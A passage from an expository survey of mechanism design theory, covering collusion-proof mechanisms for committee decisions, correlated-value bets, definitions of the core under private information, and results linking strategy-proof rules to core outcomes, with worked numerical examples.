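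Such guarantees also rule out inefficient equilibria. In any Nash equilibrium of the three-member example, each member gets at least 3, because they could get that much by being honest. The total is at least 9, and only efficient decisions can produce that much.

The mechanism achieves this by changing what coalitions can secure. Suppose the committee instead used majority rule, and two members agreed, before learning their values, to pass the reform whenever its combined value to them was positive. The pair would gain an average of 20/4 + 4/2 = 7. Giving each of the three pairs a balancing weight of 1/2 yields 10.5, which exceeds the whole committee's 9, so the core is empty. Under TU-GUM, a pair can secure only 6 and a single member 3, so the core contains exactly one division, 3 each.

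This stability depends on members being unable to make the decision outside the mechanism. Two members who each know that they value the reform at 10 can expect a total of 19 from the mechanism. If they could call an ordinary majority vote instead, they would pass the reform and keep the full 20.

### What the guarantee depends on

The group must know the probabilities. Suppose it assumes that values of −6 and 10 are equally likely, but one member has a value of 10 only a quarter of the time. The others can then again influence that member's average from honest reporting. The average is −0.5 if they report 10 and 10, 0 if they report −6 and 10, and 1.5 if they report −6 and −6.

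Members must also know nothing about one another's values beyond these probabilities. A member with a value of 10 who learns that both others will report 10 can report −6 instead. The reform still passes, and the member receives 2. TU-GUM is therefore not strategy-proof. If values are correlated, each member's own value is evidence about the others', so the guarantee can fail even if no one learns what the others will report.

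Finally, the guarantee applies before members learn their own values. Under both AGV and TU-GUM, a member who has learned that his or her value is −6 can expect a payoff of −2.5. This member would rather keep the status quo, so the group has to commit to the mechanism before members learn their values or make participation compulsory. Safronov notes that an efficient and balanced rule that everyone is willing to join after learning their values does not always exist. When one does, he shows that, for a finite list of alternatives and values that vary continuously, adding fixed sums to the pairwise payments also makes everyone willing to take part.

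Csóka (2025), in *Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms*, relaxes the first requirement. The members know the probabilities of their own future values, and the mechanism asks for these before it asks for the values themselves. In return, it offers lower guarantees. In one example, three people compete for an item. The first will value it at somewhere between 2 and 14, the second at between 5 and 11, with every value in the range equally likely, and the third at exactly 8. Each can secure what he or she would expect from an efficient and fair allocation if all three had the same probabilities as that person:

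| Person | Possible values | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 14 | 3⅔ |
| 2 | 5 to 11 | 3⅙ |
| 3 | 8 | 2⅔ |

The guarantees total 9.5, but giving the item to whoever values it most is worth about 9.94 on average, so the guarantees no longer prove full efficiency. Csóka treats honesty here as a fallback and doesn't predict that people will be honest. They may lie about their probabilities if they expect to do better, but in equilibrium nobody will accept less than their guarantee, so the total must be at least 9.5 on average.

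### Secrets inside a coalition

TU-GUM resists coalitions whose members know one another's values, but real colluders may be unable to trust what they tell each other. *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information* (Martimort and Laffont, 1997) studies coalitions whose members can make binding agreements but have private information.

In this approach, the members first accept the official rule. An imaginary organiser then proposes a side agreement that tells them what to report and how much to pay one another. The agreement must balance its own budget, give members a reason to tell the organiser the truth and be acceptable to all of them. If any member refuses it, they all play the official game separately.

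Che and Kim (2006) show in *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation* how a designer can use these difficulties. A buyer needs one of two suppliers to do a job, and their costs are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In a second-price auction, the lower bidder does the job and is paid the higher bid. If both suppliers bid their true costs, the buyer pays 2/3 on average. If they collude, the one with the higher cost bids 1, so the buyer always pays 1.

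The buyer can instead pay a fixed 2/3 to the *higher* bidder, who must then hire the lower bidder at the lower bid. In equilibrium, a supplier with cost θ bids 1/2 + θ/3, so the supplier with the lower cost still gets the job. Together the suppliers receive 2/3 whatever they bid, so collusion could raise their joint profit only by giving the job to the lower-cost supplier, who already gets it without collusion.

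Che and Kim call this "selling the firm to the coalition", since the coalition pays the designer a fixed amount and keeps everything else. They prove that with independent values, a designer can get any average payoff possible without collusion, even if all the members collude. This includes cases where the designer's best rule is deliberately inefficient, such as an auction with a high reserve price. The coalition would prefer an efficient outcome, but after paying the designer the fixed amount, it can't afford the rewards its members would need to reveal their values.

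A committee has no outside buyer to protect, and AGV already leaves its members with the whole value of the decision, so all three have no reason to collude together. The danger is that two members collude to exploit the third. Che and Kim can deal with these smaller coalitions as well, but only if the designer can name two people who belong to every coalition that might form. These two bear the risk in everyone else's payments, and honesty must be best for the others whatever values people report. TU-GUM does not require anyone to identify the colluders.

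Che and Kim also assume that people collude only after agreeing to take part. Suppliers who colluded earlier might both refuse the fixed price of 2/3 whenever their costs were higher. The method may also fail if the coalition's members dislike risk or have little cash, because the coalition bears all the risk.

### Bets on other people's reports

Correlated values undermine TU-GUM, but they give the designer a new way to detect lies. In the 1980s Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed that a designer can make each member bet on what the others will report.

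Suppose that two members' values are each −6 or 10 with equal probability, and that they match 60% of the time. Each member receives 20 if the two reports match and pays 30 if they don't. If the other member is honest, an honest member breaks even on average, since 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 30 = 0. A liar's report matches only 40% of the time, so a liar loses 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 20 = 10 on average. Larger payments can deter any lie. With enough correlation of this kind, the designer can choose the efficient alternative and charge members everything they would gain from it.

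The weaker the correlation, the larger the bets must be. If the values match 51% of the time, each member must stand to win 245 or lose 255 for a lie to cost 10 on average. Few committees could enforce such payments, and a small error in the probabilities would make a fair bet expensive.

Colluders can also coordinate the reports they are betting on. Two members with different values together lose 60 if they report honestly, but win 40 if they agree to report the same value.

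Laffont and Martimort (2000), in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, find that a designer who has to prevent collusion must accept some inefficiency, which disappears only as the correlation between agents' private information becomes almost perfect. They also find that a slight correlation makes only a slight difference when agents can collude, whereas the theory without collusion has the odd implication that even the slightest correlation lets the designer take all the gains.

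Their model has two members with two possible values each. Che and Kim show that adding a third member usually changes the answer. To sell the firm to the coalition, the designer needs payments that preserve each member's incentives and add up to the right total in every case. With two members and two values each, there are 8 payments and 12 equations. Adding a third member with three possible values gives 36 payments and 29 equations, and a solution almost always exists. The designer can then take all the gains even if everyone colludes.

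This does not protect outsiders from a smaller coalition. Safronov points out that if a coalition acts as one player, its possible combinations of values can easily outnumber those of the outsiders. In a three-member committee where each member has two possible values, a pair has four possible combinations but the third member can make only two reports, so bets on those reports cannot distinguish all four. Che and Kim leave open whether a designer can stop such coalitions when values are correlated, and at what cost.

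### The core when values are private

Private information also complicates the definition of the core, because a coalition's members may not know whether blocking would benefit them. In 1978 the economist Robert Wilson proposed two definitions. In the *coarse core*, a coalition can block only if it is already common knowledge among its members that all of them would gain. In the *fine core*, members can pool all their information before deciding whether to block. Wilson showed that under standard assumptions the coarse core of an exchange economy always contains at least one allocation, but the fine core may be empty.

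Suppose the committee with values of −6 or 10 uses majority rule, the status quo is in place, and members 1 and 2 consider passing the reform. Under the coarse definition, they cannot act, because neither knows the other's value and a plan to pass the reform regardless would hurt anyone with a value of −6. Under the fine definition, they pass it whenever at least one of them has a value of 10. If their values differ, the member who gains 10 compensates the one who loses 6.

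The coarse definition seems too strict, since two people who both want the reform could easily say so. The fine definition is too permissive, because it allows a plan that the members cannot carry out if they have to rely on each other's word. Compensation must average at least 6 to satisfy a member with a value of −6. But if it is more than 5, a member with a value of 10 does better by claiming a value of −6, in the hope of receiving the payment instead of making it.

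In 2007 Roger Myerson developed a definition that accounts for such temptations. It requires blocking plans to give members a reason to be honest, and it measures gains in *virtual utility*, which adjusts a member's actual utility for the cost of deterring lies. Members 1 and 2 have a plan that gives them a reason to be honest. If their values differ, they can toss a coin and pass the reform, with a payment of 8, only on heads. A member who pretends to have a value of −6 then receives the payment only half the time and risks losing a reform that both members want.

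The pair must give up some of these opportunities to keep both members honest, but fewer than half. The best plan passes the reform in five out of six of the cases where their values differ, with a payment of 6. It is worth an average of 6⅔ to the pair, compared with 7 if each member knew the other's value.

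## When do strategy-proof rules choose outcomes in the core?

A strategy-proof rule does not have to choose an outcome in the core, as the committee's majority vote on the reform shows. In some settings, though, every strategy-proof rule that meets a few basic requirements must do so. The link is strongest when people own objects they can refuse to trade, and much weaker when one decision binds everyone.

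### Voting without money

With three or more alternatives, most voting rules give someone a reason to lie. Suppose five members each vote for one alternative, the one with the most votes wins, and ties go to whichever comes first in the alphabet. Two members vote for a, two for b and one for c, so a wins. If the member who voted for c prefers b to a, that member does better by voting for b, so that b wins.

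Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that this problem is general. *On the different forms of individual and group strategic behaviour* (Barberà, Berga and Moreno, 2017) states the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem for rules that pick one winner from the members' rankings. If members may rank the alternatives in any order and at least three alternatives can win, every strategy-proof rule is dictatorial, meaning that one particular member always gets his or her favourite among the alternatives that can win. Under majority rule, the other members can block the dictator's choice whenever most members prefer the same alternative to it.

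Better rules exist when preferences are *single-peaked*. The alternatives lie along a line, as spending levels do, and each member has a favourite point, or peak. Members like alternatives less the further they are from their peak in either direction. If an odd number of members report their peaks and the group adopts the median, nobody has a reason to lie. A member whose peak is above the median can change the outcome only by reporting a peak below it, which moves the outcome further from their own peak.

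The same reasoning applies to groups. Suppose a group's false reports raise the outcome and all its members gain. Their peaks must all be above the original median, since anyone else would lose from an increase. But then their honest reports were already above the median, so changing them could not raise it. The median peak is also in the core of majority rule without money.

Moulin showed in 1980 that other strategy-proof rules work similarly. Any such rule that treats n members alike and can select any point must choose the median of their peaks and n − 1 fixed points. For example, with three members and both fixed points at the bottom of the range, the lowest peak wins. A majority could block this outcome under majority rule, but not if any increase needed everyone's consent. *Stable outcomes in simple cooperative games* (Demange, 2024) extends the result that stable outcomes exist from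 lines to median graphs, networks where any three points have a unique median.

When a group decides several questions at once, a strategy-proof rule can choose an outcome that everyone likes less than some other outcome. Suppose that a club's three members vote separately on three candidates, each of whom needs two votes. Each member values two candidates at 1 and the third at −3, and each dislikes a different one. Every candidate is admitted by two votes to one, so each member gets 1 + 1 − 3 = −1. All three would rather admit nobody, so the whole club can block the result even if no money changes hands.

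When side payments are possible, the median rule can also choose an outcome outside the core, because it ignores how much members care. Suppose a committee of three decides whether a library should open one, two or three days a week. Member 1 prefers one day, member 2 prefers two and member 3 prefers three. For each day the choice differs from their favourite, members 1 and 2 each lose 1, while member 3 loses 5.

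| Days open | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | −1 | −10 | −11 |
| Two | −1 | 0 | −5 | −6 |
| Three | −2 | −1 | 0 | −3 |

The median is two days, but member 3 can pay member 2 an amount of 2 to support three days, which raises member 2's utility from 0 to 1 and member 3's from −5 to −2. Allowing payments also leaves this committee's core empty. Under majority rule, the three pairs can secure total utilities of −1, −2 and −1, so a core outcome would need to give the three members a total of at least −2, and the committee can reach only −3.

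### People who own what they trade

Sonmez (1999), in *Strategy-Proofness and Essentially Single-Valued Cores*, found a much closer link between strategy-proofness and the core when people exchange objects without money. Each person starts with some indivisible goods, and a rule reassigns them according to reported preferences. The rule is *individually rational* if it leaves nobody worse off than with their original goods. A coalition blocks an outcome if its members can redistribute their original goods among themselves so that some member gains and none loses.

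Sonmez makes two assumptions about preferences:

- People are indifferent between an allocation and the starting point exactly when they keep their original goods. Someone who does not trade therefore does not care what the others do.
- For any allocation that a person likes at least as much as the starting point, that person could also have a preference that moves the starting point up to just below it. The allocation's ranking against everything else stays the same.

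Under these assumptions, a rule that is strategy-proof, efficient and individually rational must choose from the core whenever the core is non-empty. If such a rule exists, each person must also be indifferent between all core allocations.

The proof takes any core allocation a and first changes everyone's preferences so that keeping their own goods ranks just below a. Let b be any allocation that is efficient and individually rational under these new preferences. The people who trade at b must like it at least as much as a, or they would rather keep their own goods. They trade only among themselves, so if any of them strictly preferred b, they could have blocked a. This means nobody prefers b to a, and since b is efficient, everyone is indifferent between them. The rule must therefore choose an allocation that everyone finds equivalent to a.

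The proof then restores the true preferences one person at a time. If the rule now gave that person something worse than a, they would gain by reporting the changed preference instead. If it gave them something better, someone who really had the changed preference would gain by reporting the true one. So that person must still get something exactly as good as a, and efficiency and individual rationality ensure the same for the others. When all the true preferences have been restored, everyone therefore has something exactly as good as a. The argument works for every core allocation, so everyone must find all core allocations equally good.

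The theorem's conclusion holds in a market where each person owns one house. Suppose that owners 1 and 2 each like the other's house best, and owner 3 likes house 1 best. In the only core allocation, owners 1 and 2 swap houses, and owner 3 cannot prevent this by lying about their preferences. When preferences in such markets are strict, the rule that selects the core allocation is the only one that is strategy-proof, efficient and individually rational.

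Forming couples is different because the core can contain more than one matching. Suppose that Adam prefers Carla and Ben prefers Dana, but Carla prefers Ben and Dana prefers Adam, and everyone would rather have either partner than stay single. One core matching gives both men their favourites, and another gives both women theirs. If the rule picks the first, Carla can claim that she would rather be single than with Adam, which leaves only the second in the core. If the rule picks the second, Adam can claim that he would rather be single than with Dana, which leaves only the first. By Sönmez's theorem, no strategy-proof rule for this problem is both efficient and individually rational.

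Takamiya (2003), in *On strategy-proofness and essentially single-valued cores*, proves a converse. If the core is never empty and everyone is always indifferent among its allocations, then any rule that selects from it is strategy-proof, and no group can misreport so that all its members gain. The result requires a sufficiently varied set of possible preferences. If a person prefers y to x under one preference, then for any second preference the set must contain a third that ranks x at least as high as the first does and y at least as high as the second does.

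Suppose that honest reports lead to x and a group's false reports lead to y, which all its members prefer. If each member instead has the mixed preference, both x and y remain in the core, because neither has fallen in anyone's ranking, so everyone must now be indifferent between them. Outsiders still have their true preferences, so they are truly indifferent. But the group's members truly prefer y, so x was inefficient and could not have been in the core.

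Takamiya's counterexample shows that without the mixed preferences, a person can gain by lying under a rule that chooses from the core. Person 1 truly ranks four allocations z, y, x, o from best to worst, where o is the starting point, but could also report y, z, o, x. If person 1 is honest, x is the only core allocation. The false report ranks o above x, so person 1 could block x by refusing to trade. Under that report, y is the only core allocation, and person 1 truly prefers y to x.

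### When the core contains many divisions

These results offer little help when people can pay one another, because the core then rarely contains only one division of the gains. If a seller values a house at 10 and a buyer values it at 16, every price from 10 to 16 is in the core. If a rule that always chooses a core price sets it at 13, the seller has a reason to claim a value of 15, because every core price would then be at least 15.

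Demange (2006) proves in *The strategy structure of some coalition formation games* that this problem is general when people split into separate coalitions and care only about their own coalition and money. Under any rule that chooses from the core, a person who gets less than their best core payoff can gain by exaggerating the value of staying alone. So the rule is strategy-proof for everyone only if it gives everyone their best core payoff at once.

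The committee fits this model if the reform needs all three votes, since the members either join together or stay with the status quo. Each member's best core payoff is the whole gain of 1, and only one of them can have it. Dividing the gain differently would only change who has a reason to lie. The impossibility of balancing the budget leads to the same conclusion, because a strategy-proof rule that always chose a core outcome would be efficient and waste no money, which no Groves mechanism can achieve.

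A core rule can still be strategy-proof for some people. Demange considers lists of permitted coalitions that guarantee a core for all preferences. With such a list, a core rule is strategy-proof for a set of people exactly when it always gives each of them their *incremental value*, the amount by which the group's greatest total value would fall without them. No rule can do this for two people who can belong to the same permitted coalition. A rule can do it for buyers who each want one object, because no permitted coalition contains two buyers. If a seller values a painting at 0 and two buyers value it at 5 and 3, a price of 3 gives the buyers their incremental values of 2 and 0. An auction in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid produces this outcome.

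### Refusing to block

Demange (1987), in *Nonmanipulable Cores*, asks whether coalitions have an incentive to use their blocking power truthfully. Suppose a proposal is outside the core, but every coalition that could block it needs the same member, who prefers the proposal to every core outcome. That member does better by not objecting. Demange says that a coalition can manipulate the core if its members can misreport their preferences and so bring into the core an outcome they all prefer to everything in the true core.

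Suppose four people can earn 10 together. Persons 2 and 3 can earn 4 as a pair, as can persons 2 and 4, while persons 1, 3 and 4 can earn 8. All other coalitions earn nothing. Person 1 can get at most 4 in the core, with 2 for each of the others. Persons 1, 3 and 4 must get at least 8 between them, so person 2 gets at most 2. Persons 3 and 4 must then get at least 2 each, or one of them could do better by pairing with person 2. If person 1 pretends to dislike the three-person coalition enough to lower its worth to 6, the division (6, 4, 0, 0) enters the core.

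Such manipulation is impossible for any permitted coalition if the list of permitted coalitions guarantees a nonempty core. Demange proves that each permitted coalition then gets its incremental value in some core outcome. If false reports gave a coalition more than its incremental value, the outsiders would get less than they could secure among themselves, and they would block the outcome because their own preferences had not changed.

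Coalitions not on the list may still succeed if their members can pay one another. Suppose a seller values an object at 10 and two buyers each value it at 11. Competition raises the price to 11, so neither buyer gains. If both claim a value of 10, the price falls to 10, and the winner can share the gain of 1 with the loser.

### Efficient equilibria

Nash equilibrium is a weaker requirement than strategy-proofness, but it can still guarantee core outcomes in some settings with money. *The Relation Between Implementability and the Core* (Miyagawa 2002) shows that if a mechanism never pays anyone who keeps what they started with, and all its Nash equilibria are efficient whatever people's values, then every equilibrium outcome is in the core.

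The painting example shows why. The core price is between 3 and 5, but suppose the first buyer, who values the painting at 5, wins in equilibrium and pays only 2.5. If this buyer valued it at 2.7, the same bids would still be an equilibrium, because winning would still be better than losing and getting nothing. But that equilibrium would be inefficient, because the second buyer values the painting at 3. If losers could receive 1, the argument would fail, because a buyer with a value of 2.7 would rather lose.

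In general, suppose a coalition could block an equilibrium outcome. For the outsiders who gain from that outcome, we lower their values for everything except keeping what they started with, until they are indifferent between the outcome and keeping what they started with. The outcome is still an equilibrium, because refusing still brings them no money. The coalition can now carry out its plan while the outsiders keep what they started with, which hurts nobody and makes some member better off. The equilibrium is therefore inefficient, contrary to the assumption.

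The proof needs two conditions. People must be free to value the possible outcomes in any way, and a coalition's plan must leave outsiders able to keep what they started with. Miyagawa's example of a public good that meets the second condition is a department seminar. Any majority of the department may invite a speaker if it covers the cost, and nobody has to attend. A factory's pollution fails the condition because its neighbours cannot keep their clean air.

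The committee's reform also fails the condition under majority rule, since members 2 and 3 can impose it on member 1. It satisfies the condition under unanimity, because any smaller coalition can only keep the status quo. If the reform passed without payments in equilibrium when the values were (−3, 2, 2), it would also pass in equilibrium when they were (−3, 0, 0), where it is inefficient. An efficient mechanism that pays nobody when the status quo remains must therefore compensate member 1 in full.

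Where the core can be empty, Miyagawa's theorem implies that efficiency sometimes requires paying people who are left out. Suppose that three people each value working in a pair at 1, and value working alone or all together at 0. Only one pair can form, so the three can get at most 2 in total. Each pair could get 2 on its own, and giving every pair at least that much would take a total of 3. The core is therefore empty, and no mechanism of Miyagawa's kind can be efficient for all values in this setting.

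The result does not hold for every kind of equilibrium. If the two buyers bid in turn and the one with the higher value bids last, that buyer can match any bid up to 5 and win the tie. The other buyer then has no reason to bid above 0, so the painting sells for nothing. This outcome is efficient but outside the core.

Strategy-proofness does not guarantee a core outcome either. Suppose that one buyer wants two objects only as a pair, for 10, and two others want one object each, also for 10. The pivotal mechanism gives the objects to the last two and charges them nothing, because neither one's presence reduces what the others can get. The seller and the buyer who wants the pair can block this outcome. Miyagawa restores the link to the core by adding *non-bossiness*, which means that people cannot affect anyone else's welfare without changing what they get themselves. The pivotal mechanism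 violates this condition. If one winner reported 8 instead of 10, that winner would still get an object and pay nothing, but the other winner would have to pay 2. Miyagawa acknowledges that strategy-proofness and non-bossiness together often conflict with efficiency.

### Matching with payments

*Strategy-proofness, efficiency, and the core in matching problems with transfers* (Morimoto, 2025) shows that the core also sets a minimum for welfare under rules that are efficient, individually rational and strategy-proof for at least one side of the market, and that pay no subsidies. This minimum comes from what Morimoto calls the optimal core. *The Strategy Structure of Two-Sided Matching Markets* (Demange and Gale, 1985) showed that the core of such a market is especially orderly, and one side's favourite core outcome is often the natural choice for a strategy-proof rule.

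The sale of the painting illustrates such a minimum. Suppose a rule charged the first buyer, whose value is 5, a price of 4. If that buyer's value were 3.5, efficiency would still require selling to them, and individual rationality would limit the price to 3.5. The buyer could therefore pay less by claiming a value of 3.5. Repeating the argument with values closer to 3 shows that the buyer can pay at most 3, the lowest core price.

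If the seller's value is also private, the same argument applies to the seller. A seller who received less than 5 could claim a value between that payment and 5, and the rule would have to pay at least the claimed value. The seller must therefore receive 5 while the buyer pays only 3, which requires a subsidy of 2.

Morimoto and Serizawa (2015), in *Strategy-proofness and efficiency with non-quasi-linear preferences*, studied the rule that charges the lowest prices at which supply equals demand. When each buyer wants at most one object and there are more buyers than objects, it is the only strategy-proof rule that is also efficient and individually rational and does not subsidise losers. This holds even if a payment changes how much a buyer values an object.

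Tierney (2022), in *Incentives and Efficiency in Matching with Transfers*, establishes part of the core property without assuming efficiency. For quasi-linear preferences, he requires that no pair can both gain by misreporting, that the rule treats people alike, and that small changes in preferences cause only small changes in welfare. In a labour market, once the rule allows for differences in productivity, these conditions ensure that no worker and firm matched to others can both do better by leaving their partners for each other. However, some people who should have jobs may still not get them.

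### Decisions that bind everyone

Sonmez's theorem assumes that people who keep their own goods do not care what others do. *Strategy-proofness and essentially single-valued cores revisited* (Ehlers, 2018) keeps this assumption but extends the result to a version of the core designed for externalities. In this version, a coalition can block only with a plan that gives outsiders their original goods. Members 2 and 3 cannot meet this condition when they impose the reform on member 1.

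In *Expectations, cores, and strategy-proofness under externalities*, Fonseca-Mairena and Triossi (2023) use a different assumption that lets people have strict preferences about what happens to others. They prove that a strategy-proof, efficient and individually rational rule exists only if each person is indifferent among all efficient and individually rational outcomes. Their proof uses the starting point only as a fallback, so it also applies to collective decisions in which anyone can insist on the status quo.

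For example, suppose two members both prefer plans A and B to the status quo, but member 1 likes A best and member 2 likes B best. If the rule picks A, member 2 can claim to prefer the status quo to A. Plan B is then the only efficient outcome that leaves nobody worse off, so the rule must pick it. Member 1 can do the same if the rule picks B. So without payments, a group whose members all have a veto cannot have such a rule unless their preferences are restricted. Nash equilibrium is again less demanding. Fonseca-Mairena and Triossi-Verondini, in *Incentives and implementation in allocation problems with externalities*, find that under mild restrictions there is a mechanism whose equilibrium outcomes are the α-core.

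Under majority rule, where nobody can insist on the status quo, the only possible core outcome of a yes-or-no decision with money is the efficient alternative without payments. An ordinary vote always selects this outcome if it is in the core. If the reform is in the core, its opponents cannot have enough votes to defeat it, because they would all gain by defeating it. Likewise, if the status quo is in the core, the reform's supporters cannot have enough votes to pass it.

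If members vote honestly, majority rule therefore chooses the core outcome in the five-member committee. No rule can do so in the three-member committee, because its core is empty.
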